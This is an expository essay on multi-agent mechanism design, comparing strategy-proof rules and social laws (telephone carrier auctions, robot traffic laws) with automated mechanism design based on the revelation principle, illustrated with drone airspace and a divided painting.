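# Designing interaction rules or modelling every agent action in multi-agent mechanism design

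## Mechanisms, strategies and open agent systems

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for participants who have their own aims. The designer wants a certain result, such as an item going to whoever values it most, but cannot order anyone to bring it about and usually does not know what the participants want. The designer can choose only what each participant may do and what follows from each combination of choices. Auctions and elections are the textbook cases. Computer scientists took up the subject as networks began to connect machines with different owners. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, explains that because of this mixed ownership, an internet protocol has to allow for the preferences of the parties behind the machines.

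Delivery drones in the suburbs of Dallas–Fort Worth present the problem on a small scale. Two companies, Flytrex and Wing, run separate businesses in the same airspace. Their systems automatically exchange flight plans and adjust paths. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, reported about 8,000 deliveries in the shared zones in January and February 2026, none of which led to a conflict by Flytrex's own count. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, oversees safety, but it says the industry itself manages the airspace (FAA, 2024).

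Two cooperative firms with room to spare are easy to coordinate. In *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021) anticipate thousands of operators competing for the same take-off spots and corridors. A wedding photographer needs one position at one moment, while a delivery firm may only need to arrive within a certain time window. Only the operator knows what a route is worth to it. Under the European rules of the time, reservations were to be free and first come, first served. Seuken and colleagues point out that once the air is congested, any strategic operator should reserve as much as it can, as early as it can. The rule could work badly even with honest operators, since a surveyor who could fly at any hour might book early and block an urgent delivery.

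### Rules and ways of playing

An *action* is a single thing an agent can do at one point, such as filing a flight plan. An agent's *type* is its private information, here how much each route is worth to it. A *strategy* is a complete plan specifying which action the agent takes in every situation it may face. When each agent acts only once, its situation is just its type, so Nisan writes a strategy as a function from types to actions. The *outcome* is what results (who flies where, and when), and the *payoff* is what that outcome is worth to a particular agent. A *mechanism*, or *game form*, consists of the moves open to each agent and the outcome that each combination of moves produces.

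Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 economics Nobel for work on mechanism design, distinguishes game forms from games. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a game form links the players' possible strategies to outcomes, while a game links the same strategies to payoffs. He illustrated the difference with the American election of 2000, where the outcome was George W. Bush's victory and the payoffs were how people felt about it. The term "game form" goes back to *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973), which defines it as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". In *Power in Game Forms*, Miller (2007) recommends game forms as the right way to represent constitutions and voting procedures, which stay the same while the voters' preferences change.

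A designer can change the rules but not the agents' preferences. For example, a regulator who rewrites the reservation rule does not change what a wedding photographer wants. Someone who publishes rules for unknown agents has therefore published only a game form, and won't know the resulting game until the agents arrive with their preferences.

In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture on negotiation between machines, Rosenschein and Zlotkin make a similar point using chess. The rules for how each piece may move are what computer scientists call the protocol, and a player's way of choosing moves is the strategy. They imagine engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meeting to agree on a protocol for electronic diaries that arrange appointments with one another. Each firm would then program its own diary as it liked.

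The designer of an airspace market chooses rules for their results, which depend on how the agents play. This limits the comparison with chess, because nobody judges the rules of chess by who wins, and setting them did not require a theory of openings.

One property would let a designer predict the play from the rules. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no agent can gain by misreporting its type, whatever the others report. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* states the condition, for mechanisms that ask each agent to report its type, as

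$$u_i(\theta_i, o(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})) - \pi_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) \;\geq\; u_i(\theta_i, o(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})) - \pi_i(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})$$

$\theta_i$ is agent $i$'s true type, $\hat\theta_i$ is any other report it could make, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the reports of everyone else. The mechanism turns the reports into an outcome $o$ and a payment $\pi_i$, and $u_i$ is the value of the outcome to agent $i$. The inequality must hold for every agent, every true type and every combination of reports. First come, first served violates it because an operator gains by claiming to need more airspace than it does. The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, satisfies it.

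Strategy-proofness depends on assumptions about the agents. Gibbard proved that if players' utilities are unrestricted, only a trivial game form can guarantee each player a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. Designers usually avoid this result by assuming that agents can make payments and that an agent's payoff is the value of the outcome to it minus what it pays. The inequality above relies on that assumption. It also compares only one report with another, so it does not cover an operator that signs up under two names.

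### Three things a designer might list

Listing what the agents can do might mean listing their legal moves, their strategies or their feasible actions, and these tasks differ greatly in size.

*Legal moves* are the actions that the rules provide for, and the designer decides how many there are. A simple reservation system may need only two kinds: reserving a path and cancelling the reservation.

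A strategy is a complete plan that fixes a legal move at every decision point an agent might reach, so the number of strategies is the product of the numbers of actions available at those points. *Perfect Information Extensive Form*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a game in which one player proposes how to split two units and the other accepts or refuses. The proposer can offer three splits and so has three strategies. The responder has eight (2 × 2 × 2), because each of its strategies must fix a yes or no answer to all three offers. An agent with 10 decision points and 3 actions at each has 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 strategies, and two such agents have about 3.5 billion possible pairs of strategies.

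Even a short interaction can give an agent far more than ten decision points. Suppose that two agents each choose among three actions in each of ten rounds, and that each sees the other's past moves. Counting only those moves, an agent may face one situation in the first round, three in the second, nine in the third, and 29,524 over the whole game. The number of its possible strategies then has more than 14,000 digits. Private information increases this number further, since a full strategy covers every type the agent might have.

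These figures give the size of the strategy space, which doesn't determine how hard it is to reason about. A short proof can cover all the strategies at once. For example, one can prove that the second-price auction is strategy-proof without checking each bid separately.

*Feasible actions* are everything an agent can do, whether or not the rules provide for it. Hurwicz called the full set of legal and illegal actions the true strategy domain, and was chiefly concerned with how to make the illegal ones unattractive. In the drone case, Seuken and colleagues mention operators that split themselves into several invented identities, established firms that collude against newcomers, and an operator that flies costly detours to fill up airspace a competitor needs. They note that airlines have behaved similarly to this last operator. Every flight plan in such a detour could be legal. A designer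 who failed to anticipate the detours would have listed the possible actions correctly but misjudged the payoffs by assuming that no operator gains from a rival's loss.

A designer who writes a mechanism's complete rules has also specified every legal move. The designer cannot list every feasible action in the same way, because what an agent can do also depends on things outside the mechanism, such as other accounts, other markets, private deals and its maker's next software update.

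Formal models tend to avoid the difficulty by assuming that all possible actions are known in advance. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, describe a model by Moses and Tennenholtz that assigns to each agent, in each state of the world, a set of actions it is physically able to perform. A *social law*, a restriction fixed in advance for all agents, then permits only some of these actions. The model therefore requires a fixed set of possible actions. This is reasonable for mobile robots on a grid, one of the applications of the approach, because the builder knows every way the robots can move.

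Modelling every agent action is less reasonable in an open system, even a modest one for payments. In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot formalise NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods, and specify that a customer can send a payment order whenever the available balance covers the price. They concede that the customer's program may have crashed or the channel may be blocked, but they leave such facts out because an outside observer may be unable to see them.

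The gap is wider still with current software agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes these agents' environments as open, meaning that the agent must interpret capabilities whose relevance and effects no complete task-specific model captures. If that is right, even the agent's builder lacks a full list of its feasible actions, so the designer of the rules can hardly expect to get one from the builder.

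### What the designer of an open system does not know

An *open agent system* is one that agents built by different parties may enter and leave, and whose designer neither controls nor knows the agents' inner workings. This definition combines two usages. Artikis and Pitt call a system open when its members' internal architecture is not public, the members need not share any notion of the common good, and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. They treat entry and exit separately. Other researchers emphasise entry and exit. *PLATO* (2026), a paper on agents that learn under such conditions, distinguishes agents joining or leaving, tasks appearing or vanishing, and changes in the agents' own goals or capabilities, and leaves the third for future work.

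The designer of such a system therefore cannot see the agents' code or types, and does not know how many agents will join or whether two names belong to two agents or to one. The designer also does not know what the agents can do beyond the legal moves, or whether they will keep to those moves. Artikis and Sergot note that members may break the specification by accident as well as on purpose.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin contrast open systems with distributed problem solving, in which a single body designs all the agents and can build in any behaviour it finds to be good for the whole system. The designer of an open system can at best arrange the environment so that such behaviour is in each agent's own interest.

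Guerin (2007), in *Applying Game Theory Mechanisms in Open Agent Systems with Complete Information*, observes that agents may also not know the rules, since an agent that can move freely between systems will encounter protocols it has never seen. Guerin proposes publishing the rules in a machine-readable language, together with a recommended equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. A newcomer can then check the recommendation, which is easier than finding an equilibrium unaided.

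Some agent systems are more open than others. The Dallas drones belong to different companies, but the FAA authorises commercial operators before they share the airspace, so the designer knows who is there. McNabb's report puts the number of service providers and operators in the whole US programme at 17 in January 2026. In a marketplace that lets any program open an account, the designer knows much less about the participants. Research on predicting other agents has mostly not dealt with systems this open. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that virtually all the work it covered assumed a fixed number of agents that start at the same time. A designer who uses those methods in an open system makes the same assumption.

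### How much to model

Every designer must list some of the agents' possible actions. Nisan's formal definition of a mechanism starts with a set of possible types and a set of actions for each player, then adds the outcome function and the payments. Even the simplest reservation rule must define what counts as a reservation. But no designer can be sure that even a detailed model of an open system covers everything the agents might do. The dispute is over how much of the agents' behaviour a designer must model before trusting the rules, and there are three main positions.

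Rosenschein and Zlotkin propose that the designer choose rules under which good conduct serves each agent's own interest, and leave the strategies to the people who build the agents. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, the designer lists the agents' possible types, the probability of each and the available outcomes, and a computer searches for the best mechanism for that list. In the third approach, the designer accepts that the list is incomplete and ranks rules by their *worst-case guarantee*, the least the designer can be sure of getting across all the cases left open.

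## The case for setting rules and leaving strategies to the agents

Rosenschein and Zlotkin describe their work as a kind of social engineering for machines, but they do not tell the firms that build the machines which rules to adopt. One firm may want quick agreements, another may care most about preventing manipulation, and a third may want the highest average benefit. The researcher's job is to establish the properties of each set of rules, and the firms then choose among them.

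Dash, Jennings and Parkes (2003) start from the same division between protocol and strategy in *Computational-Mechanism Design*. More recently, Ghoroghi (2026) takes the same position in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, which considers buildings where AI agents from different vendors act for tenants, owners and operators. Ghoroghi treats such a building as an open system and argues for designing the rules under which its agents negotiate.

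Two examples from the early 1990s, a market for telephone calls and a grid of robots, show what rules can achieve.

### A market for telephone calls

American telephone customers at the time signed up with one long-distance company as their default carrier. Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined a phone that would instead choose a carrier for each call. When the customer dials, a microprocessor in the phone collects a price per minute from each company's computer at the same moment and gives the call to the lowest bidder. In their example, MCI can carry the call for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23, each including an acceptable profit. Prices could follow real costs from minute to minute, and a new company could compete by connecting a computer rather than buying advertisements.

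If the winner receives the amount it bid, MCI has little reason to bid 18. If MCI expects that nobody else will go below 22, it should bid 21. But if AT&T bids 20, AT&T gets the call, although MCI could have carried it for 2 cents less. Because good guesses are worth money, the companies will put effort into work that doesn't make calls cheaper to carry, such as paying programmers to model their rivals' bidding and trying to find out which of a rival's switching stations are down and how profitable its last quarter was.

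How far MCI should raise its bid depends on facts about its rivals. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, had worked out the equilibrium in 1961 for buyers whose values all come from the same uniform distribution, and the result carries over to sellers. Say that each of $N$ carriers has a cost $c$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 30 cents, and that they all know this. In equilibrium each carrier bids

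$$b(c) = c + \frac{30 - c}{N}$$

MCI should bid 22 cents if there are three carriers and 21 cents if a fourth joins. To find its best bid, it needs to know how many rivals it has and how their costs are distributed, and it must trust them to do the same calculation.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin then change only the payment. The lowest bidder still wins, but it receives the second-lowest bid. This is again the second-price rule, which Vickrey had proposed for sealed bids, with sellers bidding instead of buyers. A carrier's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives if it does, so it can do no better than bid its true cost.

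### Why honest bidding is best

Let $c$ be a carrier's cost, $b$ its bid and $m$ the lowest competing bid. If $b$ is below $m$, the carrier wins, receives $m$ and earns $m - c$. If $b$ is above $m$, it loses and earns nothing. A tie produces one of these two results. An honest carrier bids $b = c$, so it wins when $m$ is above its cost, which is exactly when winning is profitable.

Now suppose the carrier bids too high, with $b > c$. If $m$ is below $c$, it loses the call, as it would have with an honest bid. If $m$ is above $b$, it wins as before and receives the same $m$, because its own bid does not affect the payment. The higher bid changes the outcome only when $m$ lies between $c$ and $b$. The carrier then loses a call on which it would have earned $m - c$.

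Bidding too low, with $b < c$, makes a difference only when $m$ lies between $b$ and $c$. The carrier then wins the call, receives $m$ and loses $c - m$. If MCI bid 1 cent and the next bid were 10 cents, it would be paid 10 cents to carry a call that costs it 18.

The table gives MCI's profit in cents per minute for three possible bids.

| Lowest rival bid | MCI bids 15 | MCI bids 18 (its cost) | MCI bids 21 |
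|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 25 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

No row gives MCI a reason to bid anything but 18.

The proof depends on rivals only through the number $m$. It holds whether $m$ comes from two carriers or two hundred, and whether they bid using a careful market model or at random, so it covers every strategy a rival could use without listing any of them. MCI's programmers don't need to model AT&T, and the designer doesn't need to model either company. If a fourth carrier joins, MCI still bids 18. Vickrey counted this among the rule's main advantages, because it makes any general appraisal of the market "entirely superfluous".

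Dash and colleagues rank predictions about agents by how much one must assume to make them. A dominant strategy, such as honest bidding here, requires no beliefs about whether the others are rational or what their types are. The equilibrium of the auction in which winners receive their own bids requires both, and the beliefs about types must be correct. The ordinary ascending auction falls between the two. A bidder does best by bidding up to its true value as long as the others do the same, whatever their values. Suppose, however, that one bidder is programmed to raise its bid to $1 million as soon as the price reaches a certain figure. Another bidder may then gain by jumping past that figure so that the program never triggers. Dash and colleagues note that a ban on jump bids makes straightforward bidding a dominant strategy. With that rule, the designer no longer needs to assume that each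 bidder expects the others to bid straightforwardly.

Under the second-price rule, the caller pays 20 cents instead of 18. Rosenschein and Zlotkin accept this premium and expect it to be very small when there are many carriers. If carriers' costs are spread evenly between 10 and 30 cents, the gap between the lowest cost and the next averages 5 cents with three carriers and 1 cent with nineteen.

The comparison with 18 cents is unfair to the second-price rule, though, because MCI would not bid 18 if it were paid only its own bid. In the equilibrium above, it would bid 22 and win, and the caller would pay 2 cents more than under the second-price rule. Vickrey showed that when bidders are alike in this way, both rules produce the same average price, which is 20 cents with these figures. When bidders differ, either rule can be cheaper for the caller, but the rule that pays winners their own bids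 may then give the call to the wrong carrier even if everyone plays the equilibrium.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this idea beyond single calls. Agents report what each possible outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total. It sets payments so that each agent gains the amount by which its presence raises that total. MCI's presence lowers the cost of the call from 20 cents to 18, so MCI keeps 2 cents. Truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy, even when agents want combinations of things, such as a take-off slot at one airport and a landing slot at another.

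The proof assumes that each carrier cares only about its own profit. If AT&T expected to lose, it could bid 19 cents instead of 20 and reduce MCI's payment by a cent. AT&T would gain nothing and would risk winning at a loss, but it might do this if it wanted to weaken a rival. The carriers must also act separately, and Vickrey explicitly assumes that bidders do not collude. If AT&T and Sprint agreed to bid 40 cents, MCI would receive 40 cents and could share the proceeds with them.

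Each carrier must also know its own cost. Larson and Sandholm (2003) point out that in many applications agents must do considerable computation to find out what an item is worth to them. They analyse a second-price auction in which an agent's strategy includes how much to compute, so advising agents to bid their true value is no longer enough.

Finally, the phone must report the bids correctly. A caller who invented a competing bid of 18.1 cents would save almost 2 cents a minute. Vickrey saw the same danger in sales, where a seller could slip in a late bid just below the top one to raise the price. He suggested that a trustworthy third party collect the bids and that the winner be able to see the second-best one.

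### Robots on a grid

A social law forbids some actions outright, whereas the second-price rule changes which actions are profitable. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, study $m$ robots on a grid of $n$ rows and $n$ columns, which might represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring point, and robots collide if they occupy the same point. The robots receive destinations at random times, and the designer does not know them in advance.

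Shoham and Tennenholtz give three reasons against preventing collisions by having a single programmer write the code for every robot and foresee all their interactions. First, nobody can expect one person to control all the robots. A project at Stanford, for example, planned to put about 100 of them in one building, with individual members of the department programming them. Second, robots would arrive and leave over time, and nobody would want to reprogram all of them each time. Third, even a programmer with full control would have to work out how to handle the interactions, and the approach offers no guidance on this.

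At the other extreme, everyone programs their robots as they like, and the robots resolve each conflict as it comes up by negotiating with one another or appealing to a central controller. Shoham and Tennenholtz expect that this would swamp the controller or force the robots to negotiate at every step. They accept both methods but want them to be rarely necessary. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two will meet head-on, even if they exchange no messages.

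Their Traffic Law 1 is for robots that cannot sense one another. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed circuit, which snakes back and forth through the rows and passes through every point of the grid. Since all the robots move one step at a time in the same direction, none can catch up with another. The law guarantees that each robot reaches its destination, but only within a number of steps of order $n^2$. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot whose destination is one point behind it on the circuit has to travel 9,999 steps.

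Traffic Law 2 does much better, assuming a robot can detect others one point away. It lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the original grid, dividing the space into blocks with sides of length $2m$. Neighbouring streets run in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first, and a robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it enters a block.

The rules inside a block require a robot to enter at a set point, travel along one row and wait for a prescribed time. It must then reach the opposite corner in exactly $4m - 2$ steps, the minimum, but may choose a route that passes through its destination. A robot that entered earlier is always closer to that corner than one that entered later, so the two cannot occupy the same point.

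Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this law prevents all collisions. They also prove that a trip which would take $t$ steps on an empty grid can be completed in

$$t + 2n + o(n)$$

time units, where $o(n)$ is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with $n$ as the grid grows. For a trip of length $n$, the presence of the other robots costs at most a factor of about 3. On long trips it costs almost no extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine.

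The $2n$ comes from the prescribed wait inside the block, which saves robots from repeated stops and starts. If robots can restart quickly, the designer can drop the wait. When the first step after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as a normal step, a trip without the wait takes about $1.5t$. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that accelerate quickly may be more useful than giving them a sophisticated communication scheme.

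These theorems apply to sparsely populated grids. They assume $m = O(\sqrt{n})$, meaning that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of the grid's side length. With a constant of 1, a 100 by 100 grid can have at most 10 robots, and Stanford's 100 robots would need a 10,000 by 10,000 grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz later remark that the near-optimal results rely on $m = o(n)$, a weaker condition that still requires the number of robots to become small relative to the side length.

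For more crowded grids, with $m$ proportional to $n$ but smaller than it, they offer a stricter law. The robots need no sensors and circulate in one large loop, with some choice of route on one part of it. They can reach any destination within $4n$ steps, or 400 steps on the 100 by 100 grid, but a robot with several destinations may need more than one lap to visit them all.

### How much to restrict

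Traffic Law 1 leaves a robot nothing to decide, whereas Traffic Law 2 lets a robot with several errands choose their order, using criteria that the designer need not know. A law that banned all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot could run its errands. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore call a law *useful* only if, for any two states that matter, it leaves each agent a lawful plan that is certain to get it from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. Each added restriction makes the other agents more predictable but may remove a plan that an agent needs. Finding a useful law by computer is hard in general, but the designer has to do it only once if the system stays the same.

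Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, suggest choosing a useful law that forbids as little as possible. A law is *minimal* if no other useful law imposes only part of its restrictions. They consider robots moving between stations arranged in a ring. A law that makes every robot always move clockwise prevents collisions and lets each robot reach any station, but it also stops a robot from pausing or turning back when no other robot is near.

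Fitoussi and Tennenholtz expect systems with smaller laws to cope better when the environment or the agents' abilities change, because the agents have more options left. This is plausible, but the extra freedom can also become dangerous after a change. For example, a law that lets a robot turn back whenever the two stations behind it are empty may be safe while every robot moves one station at a time, but unsafe once a faster model arrives.

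Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, measure the trade-off in settings where actions can fail by chance. Let $E_i$ be the total reward agent $i$ could expect if it planned as though alone, with the others following some default such as standing still. A system is *$\alpha$-robust* if every agent gets at least $\alpha E_i$ when all of them follow such plans at once. Under a law, an agent can therefore count on the product $\alpha E_i$. A top speed of 10 miles per hour for all self-driving cars would give a high $\alpha$ but a low $E_i$.

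In their simplest case, two agents start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each earns a reward of 1 for reaching the other's starting corner. If they land on the same square, they are stuck and earn nothing. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee more than zero. If the law allows only clockwise moves, both are certain to earn 1. The law also makes planning much easier. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions at every step, while an agent that can plan alone considers only its own four.

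Fernandez and colleagues then tested a law that forces agents to move slowly, on grids two squares wide and of varying length. Fast moves carried a smaller penalty than slow ones but could land an agent in the wrong square, and collisions carried a very large penalty. When agents travelled in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes and fast moves succeeded 60% or 80% of the time, the law left them better off. When agents swapped corners and also had to follow a clockwise rule, slow movement helped on short grids and hurt on long ones. Without the clockwise rule, the slow-movement law only made agents worse off, because it did not make their chosen routes compatible. These are toy environments, but they show that the same restriction can be worth having in one environment and not in another, even when every agent obeys it.

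The guarantee also requires each agent not only to obey the law but to follow a plan that would be optimal if it were alone. To check the guarantee, the designer must know every agent's rewards, at least approximately. Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic theorems, by contrast, allow the other robots to do anything the law permits. By extending social laws to settings with chance and rewards, Fernandez and colleagues have brought back part of the modelling that the approach was supposed to avoid.

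### The argument and its assumptions

The general case for designing rules rests on three premises:

1. The designer cannot know the agents. Their types are private, and other people write their strategies.
2. The agents change. They enter and leave, acquire new goals and receive new software.
3. Some properties of an interaction follow from the rules alone and hold whichever strategies the agents choose.

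If all three premises are true, the designer should look for rules with such properties instead of trying to predict strategies. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because ignorance and change are reasons to distrust a model of the agents but do not show that any other method works better.

The telephone market supports the third premise, because honest bidding is best against every possible set of rival bids. It also shows that the designer's ignorance can be harmless, because proving this result does not require knowing the carriers' costs or inspecting their software.

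The robot example best supports the second premise. A new robot can join, or an old one can get a new destination, without anyone reprogramming the rest, as long as the grid does not become too crowded. The collision theorem also supports the third premise, since it holds for every lawful route. But the traffic laws depend on what the robots can do, and Traffic Law 2 fails if a robot cannot see its neighbours or cannot stop. Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that designing a law in advance is sometimes infeasible because the agents' makeup is unknown or changes over time. Their example therefore supports the argument when membership or goals change, but much less when the agents' abilities change.

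The third premise is limited to "some" properties because rules cannot deliver every combination of them. Dash and colleagues and Ghoroghi both cite a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value for an item. In general, no mechanism can at once ensure that they trade whenever the trade is worthwhile, cover its own payments and leave both willing to take part. Ghoroghi applies this to negotiations over energy-saving building work and concludes that the designer has to decide which property to relax and what consequences to accept. The available properties also depend on the setting. Rosenschein and Zlotkin found that when agents divide up delivery jobs, the same rule can make honesty the best policy in one kind of task and reward agents for hiding or inventing jobs in another.

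Each example also assumes something about how agents behave, and the telephone market assumes that carriers act in their own interest. The proof shows that an honest bid is best for the carrier, but the cheapest carrier gets the call only if the carriers do what is best for them. If a fault in MCI's software makes it bid 25, AT&T wins and the call costs 2 cents more to carry than necessary.

The traffic laws work whatever the robots' goals, such as saving time, saving energy or visiting as many places as possible, but only if every robot obeys them. Traffic Law 2 gives an individual robot no incentive to do so. A robot that skipped the prescribed wait could arrive up to $2n$ steps sooner, and it might well get away with it as long as the others obeyed. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how much damage such a robot could do.

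The telephone market also depends on its participants obeying a few rules. The winning carrier has to carry the call at the agreed price, and the phone's owner has to pay the second-lowest bid rather than the lowest.

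## The case for modelling what agents can do

The second-price rule works for a caller who knows nothing about the carriers, but it makes no use of what a caller has learned about them from years of phone records. In *Automated Mechanism Design*, Sandholm wrote in 2003 that it was astonishing how long such standard auctions had lasted, given how much companies know about one another. Sandholm expected large firms to start computing their own purchasing rules from statistics about their suppliers.

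Conitzer's lecture slides *Automated mechanism design* show how much revenue a general rule can lose. Two bidders compete for two items. Each values each item at 1 or 2, with every combination equally likely, and a bidder who values both at 2 would pay up to 6 for the pair. Conitzer reports that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism earns the seller 2.69 on average, while a mechanism computed for this situation earns 3.94, partly by refusing to sell either item when both bidders report low values. A seller using VCG would see honest bids and items going to whoever valued them most, with no sign that almost a third of the possible revenue was missing.

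General rules also work only under certain conditions. The dissertation chapter *Automated Mechanism Design*, which shares its title with Sandholm's overview, points out that VCG maximises only the agents' total benefit. Myerson's auction, the standard design for a seller who wants revenue, handles only a single item. Both need agents who can pay, yet some barter sites forbid payments and many software agents cannot make them.

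A theorem called the revelation principle lets the designer model agents by listing their types instead of their strategies, which are far too numerous to list even in a short interaction.

### The revelation principle

Take the telephone auction that pays the winner its own bid, where MCI, with a cost of 18 cents and two rivals, did best to bid 22. Now put a program between the carriers and the auction, which *Complexity of Mechanism Design* calls an interface layer:

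1. Each carrier tells the program its cost.
2. The program works out the bid that a carrier with this cost would make in equilibrium, and enters it.
3. The auction runs as before.

The program bids 22 if MCI reports its true cost of 18, and 20 if MCI claims a cost of 15. MCI could have bid 20 in the original auction, but 22 was better for it. Every lie to the program leads to a bid that MCI could already have made and had no reason to make, so MCI may as well tell the truth. The same carrier wins at the same price as before.

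The argument works for any mechanism. Let $s_i(\theta_i)$ be the strategy that agent $i$ plays in equilibrium when its type is $\theta_i$, and let $M$ turn the agents' strategies into an outcome. The new mechanism asks only for types:

$$M'(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n) = M\big(s_1(\theta_1),\dots,s_n(\theta_n)\big)$$

If an agent of type $\theta_i$ gained by reporting $\hat\theta_i$, it would also have gained in the original mechanism by playing $s_i(\hat\theta_i)$ instead of $s_i(\theta_i)$. This contradicts the assumption that the original strategies were an equilibrium.

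A designer looking for the best mechanism can therefore consider only those that ask agents for their types and give them no reason to lie. If two agents have two types each, any interaction between them, however long and complicated, has an equivalent mechanism with two possible reports per agent and four combinations of reports.

Honesty is best in the new mechanism only under the conditions that made the original strategies best in the old one. MCI's bid of 22 was best only if the other carriers bid by the same formula, so telling the program the truth is best only if the others do so too. Economists call this property, which is weaker than dominance, *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*. It means that each agent's strategy is best on average, given the probabilities of the others' types and the strategies they play. If the original strategies were dominant, honesty is dominant too.

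The proof also compares each lie only with moves in the original mechanism. If MCI can enter a second bid under another name, or agree on prices with AT&T beforehand, the carriers are playing a larger game with different equilibria. The designer can replace lists of strategies with lists of types only if the designer knows what moves the agents can make.

### Computing a mechanism

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, used the principle to turn mechanism design into an optimisation problem. The designer supplies:

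- a finite list of types for each agent, with the probability of each type;
- a finite list of outcomes;
- the utility $u_i(\theta_i, o)$ of each outcome $o$ to each type of each agent;
- an objective $g(\theta, o)$, such as the agents' total utility.

The computer has to find $p(o \mid \theta)$, the probability of choosing outcome $o$ when the agents report the types $\theta$. If the designer allows payments, the computer also has to find the payment $\pi_i(\theta)$ that each agent $i$ makes.

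Two kinds of constraint limit the search. The truth-telling constraint is the strategy-proofness condition from earlier, with a lottery over outcomes in place of a single outcome:

$$\sum_o p(o \mid \theta_i,\theta_{-i})\,u_i(\theta_i,o) - \pi_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) \;\geq\; \sum_o p(o \mid \hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\,u_i(\theta_i,o) - \pi_i(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})$$

As before, it must hold whatever the others report. A designer who is content with Bayes–Nash equilibrium averages both sides over the others' types and so has fewer constraints to satisfy. The participation constraint requires that no agent do worse than by staying away, which counts as zero:

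$$\sum_o p(o \mid \theta)\,u_i(\theta_i,o) - \pi_i(\theta) \;\geq\; 0$$

Within these limits, the computer maximises the expected value of the objective:

$$\sum_\theta \Pr(\theta) \sum_o p(o \mid \theta)\,g(\theta,o)$$

If payments matter to the designer, the objective includes them too. The unknowns in all these expressions are only added together or multiplied by known numbers, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. Ruling out lotteries makes the problem much harder in general.

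### Dividing one painting

Sandholm and the dissertation chapter both illustrate the method with a divorcing couple who own one painting. An arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse is strongly attached to the painting with probability 0.2 (the "high" type) and otherwise cares little about it (the "low" type).

| Outcome | Utility to a low type | Utility to a high type |
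|---|---|---|
| Gets the painting | 2 | 100 |
| Joint ownership | 1 | 50 |
| The other spouse gets it | 0 | 0 |
| The painting burns | −10 | −10 |

Each partner has two possible types and there are four outcomes, so the computer has to find 16 probabilities. The arbitrator wants to maximize the couple's expected total after any payments, and could reach 37.28 if he or she knew their types. The next table shows the optimal mechanism under four sets of requirements, with VCG for comparison.

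| Mechanism | Honesty is best | Both low | Only husband high | Only wife high | Both high | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed, no payments or lotteries | always | husband | husband | husband | husband | 21.6 |
| VCG | always | joint, each pays 1 | husband pays 2 and gets it | wife pays 2 and gets it | joint, each pays 50 | 31.4 |
| Computed, no payments or lotteries | if the other is honest | joint | husband | wife | burn | 32.5 |
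| Computed, lotteries | if the other is honest | husband 57%, wife 43% | husband | wife | husband 55%, burn 45% | 35.1 |
| Computed, payments | always | husband | husband | wife pays 2 and gets it | wife pays 2 and gets it | 36.9 |

Few human arbitrators would think of burning the painting when both spouses love it. The threat is meant to stop spouses who care little from pretending to care a lot. An honest wife who cares little gets 1 if her husband also cares little and nothing if he is attached, an average of 0.8. If she claims to be attached, she gets the painting whenever he cares little, which is worth 1.6 to her on average. If two claims of attachment led to joint ownership, lying would bring her 1.8 in total. Burning the painting in that case reduces this to −0.4, so she tells the truth. The drawback is that the arbitrator must actually burn it in the 4% of cases where both are attached.

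A lottery lets the arbitrator make a milder threat, because a 45% chance of burning is just enough to keep both spouses honest. With payments, the arbitrator needs no threat. Whatever the husband reports, he gets the painting unless the wife claims to be attached to it, in which case she gets it and pays 2. A low-type wife gains nothing by lying, since she would pay 2 for something worth 2 to her.

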